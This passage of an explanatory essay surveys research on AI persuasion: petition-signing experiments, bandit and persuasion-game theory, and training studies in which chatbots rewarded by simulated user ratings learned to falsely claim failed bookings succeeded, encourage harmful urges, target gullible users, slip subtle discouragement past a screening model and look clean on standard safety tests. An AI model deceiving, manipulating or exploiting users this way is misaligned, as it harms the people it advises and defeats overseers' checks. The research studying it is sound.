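Experiments on opinions would be a good guide to behaviour if the methods that change people's minds also led them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them, without revealing that aim, to sign a real petition. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and animal welfare. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

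Signing took some effort. Participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The first study, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants. Conversation with the AI increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave an additional 4.9% of their bonus (about eight pence) to the organisation behind the petition. When they had the chance to switch a donation to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. There was a small gain on a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organisation, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition on child poverty.

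The second study, in March 2026, had 9,950 responses and used newer models. It compared eight persuasion strategies, which together increased signing by 19.7 percentage points. In one strategy, the model gave facts about the issue. In others, it stirred up emotion, asked people to imagine regretting inaction, helped them plan when and how to sign, or led them step by step from shared values to a pledge. A combined strategy let the model choose among all of these. The table shows some of the results.

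| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Combined | 23.7 pp |
| Planning when and how to sign | 21.2 pp |
| Step-by-step commitment | 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting people to sign. Similarly, in the first study, instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the two kinds of instruction had almost the same effect on signing. In both studies, groups that reported learning more also tended to change their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

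Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether more people signed in the conditions that changed opinions more. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These results are weak evidence that opinion and action are unrelated. With so few data points, both are consistent with a true correlation of 0.4. The strategies also had rather similar effects on signing, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could shift each estimate by about three percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a modest relationship.

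The comparison between facts and other strategies is better evidence because the researchers assigned the strategies at random, found a similar pattern in two studies, and had committed in advance to testing for it in the second. It shows that a method can be good at changing opinions but mediocre at producing action, though not that this is always so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, an AI's advantage over professional fundraisers in changing opinions extended to real donations.

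A further analysis suggests why the methods differ. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who had. Many supporters had little room to change their opinion but had not yet signed. This fits the die-rolling experiment, where advice worked only when it recommended what people were already tempted to do.

A trainer who wants action but rewards changes of opinion could therefore train the wrong skill. Suppose a charity wants signatures but scores its AI adviser by how much each person's support rises on a questionnaire. Support is easy to measure, and it distinguishes between strategies, whose effects range from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The reward would steer the adviser towards giving facts about the issue. Based on the second study's figures, this would produce about 162 additional signatures per 1,000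 conversations, compared with 237 for the combined strategy. The charity might never notice the difference of 75 signatures, because support would still be rising.

The choice of reward also affects whom the adviser learns to persuade. Rewarding changed opinions favours whatever works on the unconvinced, while rewarding signatures favours whatever gets existing supporters to act. A large rise in signatures therefore would not show that the adviser had changed anyone's mind.

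The choice of reward may also affect honesty. Rewarding the adviser for changing opinions encourages it to supply facts, which people can at least check. A reward for signatures encourages this less, because emotional appeals and pressure to keep a commitment work at least as well. Some ways of getting signatures are harmless, such as helping a supporter find a time to sign, but others come closer to manipulation, depending on how hard the adviser pushes.

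The size of these problems outside an experiment is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversations, and signing a petition is far easier than changing a diet or getting vaccinated. They suggest that getting people to engage at all may matter more than the choice of strategy. All eight strategies increased signing substantially, so an adviser trained on the wrong one would still be effective.

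A trainer could reduce the risk by using opinions during training and then testing how the adviser affects the actions of new people. Researchers would need up to about 700 people per strategy to distinguish the best of the eight strategies from the worst by signatures alone.

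## What theory predicts when an adviser learns from responses

Once developers have chosen a reward, the adviser needs a rule for using rewards to improve its advice. The simplest rule comes from the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and learns about a machine only by playing it. For an adviser, each machine is a message, and each play is showing that message to a new target.

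### Keeping score of messages

The adviser keeps an average reward for every message and updates it each time it sends that message:

new average = old average + (reward − old average) ÷ n

Here n is the number of times the adviser has sent the message, including the latest. Suppose 30 of the first 100 readers followed a message, so its average reward is 0.30. If the next reader follows it, the reward is 1 and the average rises to 0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 101, or about 0.307. As n grows, each response moves the average less.

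The adviser also has to decide which message to send. If it always sent the one with the best average response so far, a good message that failed with its first few readers might never be tried again. The adviser could instead send the leading message nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. Or it could add a margin for uncertainty to each message's average, shrink that margin as the message gets more responses, and send the message with the highest total. Researchers call this second rule optimistic because it treats a message with few trials as though it might be very good.

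Regret measures what the adviser loses by not knowing the best message from the start:

regret after T targets = T × (reward of the best message) − (total expected reward of the messages sent)

If the best message works on 39% of readers and another works on 32%, each reader who gets the weaker one adds 0.07 to the regret. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of readers, so its average regret per reader approaches zero. A well-designed optimistic rule achieves this, but the rule that sends a random message one time in ten does not, because it never stops sending weaker messages.

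When developers train a chatbot on one reply and one score at a time, as Lambert describes, they are solving a bandit problem with an enormous number of possible messages. A language model can't keep a separate average score for each message, but training on one message also changes how likely it is to write similar ones.

### How many responses it takes

Suppose two messages differ as much as the AI and human advice promoting dishonesty did in the experiment by Leib and colleagues, with 32.4% and 38.9% of readers reporting a six. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed to compare two such rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

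n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 860 targets per message, or 850 if one rounds the rates first.

This is only an illustration, because the observed difference was not statistically significant. With about 200 readers in each group, the experiment had about a 27% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

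A person who gave each message to 20 readers would expect about six sixes from the weaker message and eight from the stronger one. By chance, the weaker message would do at least as well about 40% of the time. An adviser who saw 20 clients a week would need more than a year and a half to reach 860 readers per message, while a website with 2,000 visitors a day would need less than a day. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference between the messages quadruples the number of readers required, so the adviser would need about 3,400 per message.

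A system that pools responses from thousands of people can therefore learn things about persuasion that one human adviser cannot. This advantage is greatest when messages differ only slightly in how well they work. If one message worked on 30% of readers and another on 60%, about 42 readers of each would be enough to detect the difference, and an attentive person might notice it within a month or so. People can also learn from a client's objections or expression, which a score of 0 or 1 leaves out.

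A formal test that split 1,720 readers evenly between the two messages would have a regret of about 56 sixes, because half of the readers would get the weaker message. A bandit learner can start sending the leading message more often well before such a test would finish, at some risk of favoring the wrong one for a while.

### When the target remembers

A bandit learner assumes that today's message does not affect how well a message will work tomorrow. This is reasonable when every target is new, but a returning target may remember bad advice. To account for this, the adviser needs a state, which is a description of the situation that affects the reward and can change between rounds.

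Suppose the state is whether the target trusts the adviser. A trusting target follows advice with probability 0.9, and a distrustful one with probability 0.2. Honest advice earns the adviser 1 if the target follows it, and it preserves trust. Self-serving advice earns 3 if the target follows it, but it permanently destroys trust even if the target doesn't follow it. The adviser meets the same target for ten rounds.

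| Plan | Calculation | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit at once and in every later round | 2.7 + 9 × 0.6 | 8.1 |
| Give honest advice in all ten rounds | 10 × 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Give honest advice for nine rounds, then exploit | 9 × 0.9 + 2.7 | 10.8 |

Each round that the adviser waits before exploiting the target's trust adds 0.3 to its total, because honest advice to a trusting target earns 0.9 and self-serving advice to a distrustful one earns only 0.6. The adviser therefore stays honest until the last round, when trust has no further use, and then gives self-serving advice. A longer horizon adds more honest rounds before that one.

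An adviser that counts only the present round exploits immediately, because exploitation earns 2.7 and honesty earns 0.9. In this example, a horizon of two rounds is enough to change that, because exploiting now earns 3.3 over the two rounds, while honesty now and exploitation next earns 3.6. If the horizon moves forward with each round, the adviser keeps putting off exploitation until no next round remains. If the relationship has no fixed end, permanent honesty earns the most as long as the probability that the target returns after each round is above about 86%.

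These results depend on how much the adviser loses when the target stops trusting it. If distrustful targets followed advice 40% of the time, the adviser would earn 13.5 by exploiting the target at once, more than the 10.8 from waiting. An adviser has less reason to be honest with a target who cannot do without it or has no other source of advice.

The target must also be able to recognise bad advice. If he discovered only one in ten pieces of self-serving advice, an adviser that exploited him in every round would expect to earn about 19.7. With these payoffs, honesty earns the adviser more than exploitation only when the target discovers at least about one in five. Advice on pensions or health may take years to prove bad, so a ten-round relationship might end before he notices anything.

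If the adviser instead meets ten different trusting people, it can earn 2.7 from each, or 27 in total, because nobody returns to punish it. Bad reviews could restore some of the penalty by making the next visitor distrustful from the start. Researchers have also tested trained systems in trust games against real players, whose trust may not follow such a simple rule.

In their 2024 paper on preferences that AI systems can influence, Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of the same problem. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead always picks the clickbait, but one that optimizes over a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. They say this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

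### How much a rational target will believe

The trust example uses an assumed probability that the target follows advice. Economists instead derive this probability from what the target knows about the adviser's interests. In their models, a rational target treats a message as evidence and asks how likely the adviser would have been to send it if the truth were different.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk, which is advice that costs nothing to give and that nobody can verify. Suppose a gym visitor wants to spend the right amount each month, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The adviser knows the right amount but wants the visitor to spend £10 more. If the visitor believed exact figures, the adviser would name one £10 too high, so the visitor can't take exact figures at face value.

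In the most informative outcome, the adviser can convey only whether the right amount is below or above £30. The visitor then spends the midpoint of the range indicated, either £15 or £65. If the right amount is exactly £30, the adviser would like him to spend £40, which is equally far from £15 and £65, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the adviser wanted him to spend at least £25 more than the right amount, he could learn nothing from its messages. More persuasive wording wouldn't help the adviser, because the visitor responds only to the information he can infer from a message.

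*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the adviser more power by letting it commit in advance to a rule for revealing information, and the receiver knows this rule. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

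The prosecutor can choose which investigation to conduct, but he cannot forge its results. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, his best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge knows that such a result is right exactly half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although only 30 are guilty.

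The judge's belief in guilt can rise after one result only if it falls after another, because her beliefs must average out to the original 30%. If she needs to be 50% sure to convict, the prosecutor can convince her in at most 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%, of cases. But the judge gains nothing from his investigation, because she makes the right decision in 70% of cases, the same share as if she had acquitted everyone. The target's rationality therefore limits what the adviser can gain, but the target may still get no benefit from the advice.

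Sobel (1985) studied repeated advice in *A Theory of Credibility*. In his model, the target does not know whether the adviser is a friend who shares her interests or an enemy with opposing interests. She learns after each round whether the advice was true. An enemy can tell the truth for a time to build credibility, then lie when more is at stake. Once she catches the lie, she knows he is an enemy and stops listening.

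Suppose a target begins with even odds and expects an enemy to tell the truth 60% of the time. After one true piece of advice, the probability that the adviser is a friend rises to 62.5%, and after five it reaches about 93%. This explains the pattern in the ten-round example, where honesty makes a later lie more profitable. A good record is therefore weak evidence about how an adviser will behave when a decision matters much more than earlier ones did.

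### Learning to persuade over many rounds

In the prosecutor's case, both sides know how common guilt is, and the prosecutor knows how sure the judge needs to be. An adviser that starts without such knowledge has to learn it from its targets. Theorists measure two losses from this learning. The first, called regret, is how much worse the adviser does than it would have with the best rule that a rational target would obey. The second, which Bacchiocchi and colleagues (discussed below) call violation, is what the targets lose by following recommendations that were not in their interest.

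Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, study a sender who meets the same receiver over T rounds. In each round, the receiver makes several decisions in a row while chance events occur that she can't fully observe. She considers how each action will affect her later choices. The sender sees the events and recommends actions, but does not know in advance how likely each event is. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, recommendations worth following in every round. While the sender is still learning the probabilities, some recommendations may be bad for the receiver.

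Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Persuasion Processes*, model an adviser who meets a stream of new receivers, each of whom cares only about the immediate result. Each receiver's action affects the situation in which the adviser meets the next. They give the example of a streaming service that uses what it knows about its films to steer users and maximise views. An earlier version of the model, by Wu and colleagues (2022), assumed that the service already knew what users wanted. Bacchiocchi and colleagues instead assume that it starts out knowing nothing about users' preferences, how often each kind of film turns up or how the situation will change.

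How much the adviser can achieve depends on the feedback it gets. With full feedback, it learns after each run how every available action would have turned out for itself and the receiver in the situations that arose. With partial feedback, it learns only how the recommended actions turned out. The algorithm is optimistic in the same sense as the bandit rule. With partial feedback, it first explores for many runs, and a setting α, between ½ and 1, determines how many.

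With full feedback, both regret and violation grow roughly as √T. With partial feedback, regret grows as T^α and violation as T^(1 − α/2). The table shows the resulting values for 10,000 runs, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms.

| Feedback | Adviser's regret | Cost to targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 100 |
| Partial, α = ½ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Partial, α = ⅔ | 464 | 464 |
| Partial, α = ¾ | 1,000 | 316 |

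More exploration reduces the adviser's reward but protects later targets from bad recommendations. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off for both sides. Their proof compares two worlds in which the adviser earns reward only from action A. Receivers prefer A in one world and B in the other, and the adviser can't tell at first which world it is in. Recommending A may therefore harm receivers, while recommending B may give up reward without helping them. Bernasconi and colleagues find a similar trade-off for a single farsighted receiver, but their proof that it is the best possible covers only α up to ⅔.

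The omitted constants can be large. The exploration phase lasts for T to the power α, multiplied by the number of combinations of state, outcome and action. With ten states, five outcomes and four actions, there are 200 combinations. At α = ½, exploration would take 200,000 runs out of a million. With only 10,000 runs in total, it would not finish. A conversation in ordinary language has far more possible states, so the growth rates don't predict how fast a chatbot would learn.

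An adviser can shorten this process by using what it has learned elsewhere. Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender that faces a series of similar persuasion problems and carries its knowledge from one to the next. For each unknown quantity, it mixes the average from the current problem with the average from earlier ones. After n observations, the current average gets this weight:

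weight = n ÷ (n + κ)

κ is the noise within a problem divided by the variation between problems. Suppose a chain of gyms wants to estimate what share of visitors train often enough to benefit from an annual plan. The share averages 40% across its existing gyms, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so κ is about 25. At a new gym, eight of the first ten visitors would benefit. The new data get a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 25), so the estimate is about 51%, rather than 80%. After 25 visitors, the old and new data have equal weight.

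Turna and colleagues prove that this sharing lowers the bounds on average regret when the problems are similar. With 10,000 runs per problem, the 200 combinations above and κ = 25, their full-feedback bound is about 41% lower than without sharing. With a million runs it is only about 7% lower, because the new problem then provides enough data of its own. The method assumes that the sender knows how noisy and varied the problems are, which a real developer would have to estimate.

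In another version of the model, receivers belong to a few unknown types and the sender sees only which action each one takes. This is closer to an adviser trained on people's choices. The average regret per problem still grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but more slowly when the best strategies for the different problems are alike. Pooling across problems therefore lets an adviser do better with a new group of people before it has learned much about them.

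### Where real people depart from the model

In all these models, learning brings the adviser closer to the best result it could get from a rational target. In the prosecutor's case, that is a 60% conviction rate, however long he practises. This limit depends on several assumptions about the target, which are often false.

The target has to know the adviser's policy, or at least its interests. A deployed system follows a fixed policy between updates, which resembles the prosecutor's commitment, but its users can't inspect that policy. In the online shopping experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people a chatbot tried to steer noticed any bias. If a judge wrongly believed that the investigation was always accurate, a prosecutor could report guilt every time and win every case.

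Suppose some judges are credulous in this way and the others know the prosecutor's rule. If the prosecutor reports guilt every time, he convinces only the credulous judges, whereas the best investigation for persuading rational judges convinces both groups in 60% of cases. Training on convictions would therefore favour constant accusations only if more than 60% of judges were credulous. If the prosecutor could recognise the credulous judges, he could always report guilt to them and use the investigation with the rest. With 30% credulous judges, his overall conviction rate would be 72%.

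The target also has to weigh evidence correctly. A rational target can't do worse on average with advice than without it, because he could ignore it. The quiz experiments of Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that people don't always weigh advice this well. DeepSeek's wrong advice lowered its targets' accuracy more than its right advice raised it. If they had received right and wrong advice equally often, they would have scored about 4.6 points below people who worked alone. The same calculation for Claude gives a loss of about 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

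Finally, the models assume that advice works only by changing beliefs. But in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, helping people plan when to sign worked better than giving them facts. A target who already meant to sign and only needed a reminder hasn't misjudged any evidence, yet the reminder still earns the adviser a reward. The models of rational persuasion don't account for such a message, but a bandit learner would find it from rewards alone.

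The bandit model has the opposite weakness. It allows for any response rates but treats them as fixed. If people grow wary of a common trick, an average based on old responses will overstate how well the trick works now. An adviser can give recent responses more weight, but it then has fewer responses to learn from and can no longer detect the smallest differences in response rates.

### The incentive to change the judge

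The persuasion games also assume that the target's preferences stay the same. The prosecutor can change how likely the judge thinks guilt is, but not how sure she needs to be before she convicts. An adviser that advises someone repeatedly might change both. If its reward depends on the person's reactions, the adviser could then get more reward by changing how the person judges its advice than by improving the advice.

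Carroll and colleagues' model includes a cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person can score the same action differently once this state changes. In their definition, a system influences a person if his state develops differently than it would have had the system done nothing. An incentive to influence exists if every policy that earns the maximum reward influences the person.

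In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob hates this at first, and his reaction counts as −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, whose reaction to each later showing counts as +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

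They prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent switch from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, the switch is optimal over a long enough horizon. This is because the adviser loses reward only once, when it changes the person, but keeps gaining afterward. If influencing a person lowered the adviser's reward by 5 points and then added 0.1 per step, the gain would exceed the loss after 50 steps.

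A longer horizon can therefore favour honesty or undue influence. It favours honesty in the trust example because losing trust lowers the adviser's future rewards, but it favours undue influence in Bob's case because changing his preferences raises them. A long horizon protects people only from influence that they will later punish, and someone whose standards have changed may no longer see anything wrong with the influence.

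Developers could try to solve this by choosing whose judgment provides the reward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so and find weaknesses in all of them.

| Judgment that provides the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
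| Those the person would have held without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person's for the next step only | Still rewards influence that works at once, such as clickbait |
| One that developers select as correct | Requires developers to decide which judgment is correct |
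| All the judgments the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer the system's absence | May allow only inaction |

They think the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences is closest to judgment at the end, because raters compare replies after reading them. A reply can then score well by persuading the rater that it is good, for example by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. A developer who asks people at the end of a conversation whether the advice was helpful faces the same problem.

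Relying on a person's original preferences isn't safe either. Suppose a man starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his unhealthy habits of thought. If developers train the chatbot on the preferences he has at that point, it may keep encouraging those habits after he has begun to doubt them. Asking him again later may not help, since by then the chatbot may have strengthened his attachment to them. Developers who regularly collect new responses from people their adviser has already influenced face the same problem.

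The mathematics also can't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers in Bob's example could, with a different story, describe influence that seems desirable. A good teacher may also annoy a pupil at first and earn his thanks later. Their last option avoids this judgment by allowing only policies that the person would prefer to having no system, whatever preferences he might come to hold. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

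A system may still not discover such an incentive during training. To learn that converting Bob increases its total reward, it has to keep showing him content he hates until his reactions change, and then connect the later rewards with the earlier losses. It can't learn this in training if its horizon is shorter than that sequence. However, when developers trained language models on feedback from simulated users, they observed attempts to influence the source of the reward, so the incentive is not only theoretical.

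## Training on simulated people

Theory predicts that training AI on people's responses creates an incentive to manipulate them, and researchers have used simulated people to test whether models trained with ordinary methods learn to act on it. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation where the researchers expected problems.

### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

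They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer, Meta, had already trained it to behave safely. They then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, each in a different invented situation, so every round brings new targets.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. From 160 conversations, this rule keeps ten of each and discards the rest.
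4. They update the chatbot on the labelled conversations and start again with the new version, until the ratings stop rising.

The update method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Many preference-training methods need two replies to the same message and a judgment about which is better. Chatbot users rarely provide such comparisons, because they usually see one reply, which they may rate with a thumbs up or down. KTO uses single replies labelled good or bad, and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. In the iterated version, each update uses new conversations with the latest chatbot. KTO doesn't supply new tactics, so the chatbot can learn a harmful one only after writing something similar by chance.

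| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the chatbot learned | Replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the urge | 1 |
| Booking | A ticket, room or table, when the booking system has failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking | 2 |
| Advice on an action | Help deciding whether to do something risky | To leave out the risks and encourage it | 2 |
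| Politics | A response to a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | 1 |

Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved acceptably, apart from some of its advice on risky actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few updates and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

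The booking setting provides the clearest evidence because it doesn't require unusual users. Only the chatbot sees the error message, so a user who reads that the booking succeeded has good reason to be pleased. The simulated users tended to give low ratings to an honest report of the failure. The trained chatbot told one user that it had reserved a table for an anniversary dinner, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

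The simulation of advice on risky actions is less realistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. If the simulated user decides to take the harmful action, the simulation gives him a good experience, which can raise his later ratings. A transplant patient who skips his medication might feel fine that day, but other people would regret following bad advice before they could rate it. The result still shows that a chatbot can learn to change what a user does when the action leads to a better rating later in the conversation.

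The researchers acknowledge that the booking system's constant failures are unrealistic too. Harmful behaviour also emerged in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler training method, in which models imitate only the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but took longer. All these models date from 2024, and the experiments don't show how easily current commercial models would learn the same behaviour.

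### Targeting a small minority

Many people in therapy would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement of a habit they know is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of simulated users. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

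Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while advising the rest appropriately. In one example, two nearly identical users each worried that his anger was damaging his marriage and his work. The chatbot helped the independent one look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his family and staff were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

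How the researchers selected conversations may have contributed. They kept the best-rated sixteenth (6.25%) as positive examples. If they selected from all conversations together and the 2% of users who were gameable gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. A company that trained only on its users' strongest reactions could give a small minority similar influence.

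In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clues:

- When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to use this arbitrary difference faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility.
- When there were no notes and the users' messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
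- When both groups began with identical messages, it had to rely on their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

Faint clues are less useful when gameable users are rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any clue that makes a user more likely to be gameable is enough. If 2% are, the odds that a user is gameable are 1 to 49 before any clue, so the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The 2% result therefore shows that a chatbot can exploit a small group with a clear marker, but not that it could find the group from faint clues. A commercial chatbot that stores months of notes on each user might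 accumulate enough clues to do so.

### Two attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety examples into each update, drawn from two public datasets of judgments about chatbot replies, one of them from Anthropic. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The chatbot may have learned to behave well in situations like those in the safety data while still encouraging harm in the therapy conversations.

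They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen conversations before each update and veto harmful ones. They tried giving it a general instruction, a set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Screening often reduced harm, but none of these versions was clearly the best.

GPT-4o-mini screened out much of the harmful material from the therapy and politics training conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies. It had trained on borderline conversations that passed the screening, and its replies became more harmful than those examples.

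Screening backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot agreed that it could be, and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This advice concealed that the chatbot couldn't make the booking, though it could be reasonable in another conversation.

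GPT-4o-mini often missed such replies, even though its input included the error and an instruction to treat hiding errors as deceptive. Once screening removed the obvious lies, training favoured the best-rated replies that remained. Training can therefore shift a chatbot from lying to subtle discouragement if the screening model is better at detecting lies.

### Why standard tests missed the problem

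The researchers then ran three public tests, one for toxic language and two for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's quiz answers. The second measures how strongly the model's feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

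| Therapy chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with added safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When all users were gameable, two of the scores rose, which a careful developer might have taken as a warning. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. The chatbot trained with safety examples scored better than the original, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A company that relied on these tests could conclude that its safety training had worked.

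The tests use quiz questions, pieces of work and unfinished sentences, which don't contain the clues that trigger the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those in the training data, but outsiders usually don't have that data. Even with such conversations, a language model acting as judge can miss subtle manipulation. The harmful behaviour sometimes spread to new situations; for example, the chatbot trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings.

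The researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before each reply. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, but it often showed a willingness to manipulate them. In one case, it planned to validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs so that he would keep coming back. The prompt pressed the chatbot hard to explain its motives, and the researchers caution that such explanations may not reflect how it produces its replies.

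### Rewarding changes of attitude

A rating shows whether a target liked a reply, while other experiments reward the adviser for changing the target's mind. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to persuade another language model to accept a controversial claim. They instructed the target to oppose the claim at first. After each of its turns, they asked how strongly it agreed with the claim and with the opposite claim, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They asked about both because language models sometimes agree with two contradictory statements. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1:

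agreement = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) ÷ 8

When agreement rose, the persuader's main reward was:

reward = rise in agreement ÷ (1 − agreement before the turn)

The persuader therefore receives a reward of about 0.33 for raising a sceptic's agreement from 0.25 to 0.50, but a reward of 1 for raising the agreement of a target that mostly agrees from 0.75 to 1. Han and colleagues chose this formula because they consider high agreement harder to increase. If agreement falls, the penalty is the drop divided by the previous level of agreement.

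The full ToMAP system also has the persuader list likely objections before each turn, and gives it a separate program's estimate of how strongly the target holds each one. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, across three sets of topics when persuader and target each spoke three times. Training used only the Qwen2.5 target.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5 target | Llama 3.1 target | Phi-4 target |
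|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, after RL | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, full ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, before training | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, after RL | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, full ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

RL made both persuaders considerably more effective against the target they trained on. With the full system, each moved the three targets more on average than GPT-4o, a much larger model that moved them by 12.5 points without this training. The extra information did not help the untrained Qwen model, so the persuader had to learn how to use it.

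However, ordinary RL made the Qwen persuader less effective against Phi-4 than it had been before training. It had apparently learned something that worked on Qwen2.5 but was counterproductive with Phi-4. The Llama persuader's skills carried over much better.

Han and colleagues found it difficult to train the persuader on whole conversations, so they rewarded it for the change in attitude after each turn. It could see the earlier conversation, but it was trained to consider only the effect of its next turn. In longer tests with the Qwen2.5 target, the Qwen persuader trained with ordinary RL stopped making progress after the first few turns. After ten turns, it was about 1.2 points ahead of the untrained model, while full ToMAP was 11.9 points ahead. Estimating the target's changing objections therefore helped the persuader keep making progress in longer conversations, even though it had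 been trained one turn at a time.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over longer horizons, of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful than it did with one or two steps. This doesn't show that longer horizons are safe, because the training method may have been too weak to exploit them.

According to labels assigned by GPT-4o, the persuader trained with full ToMAP found common ground, made concessions and answered likely objections more often than the untrained model, and made fewer emotional and social appeals. This may reflect what persuades a language model, and the labels don't establish whether the persuader's facts were true. Still, training on responses can favour argument when the target rewards it.

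### Sales, votes and engagement

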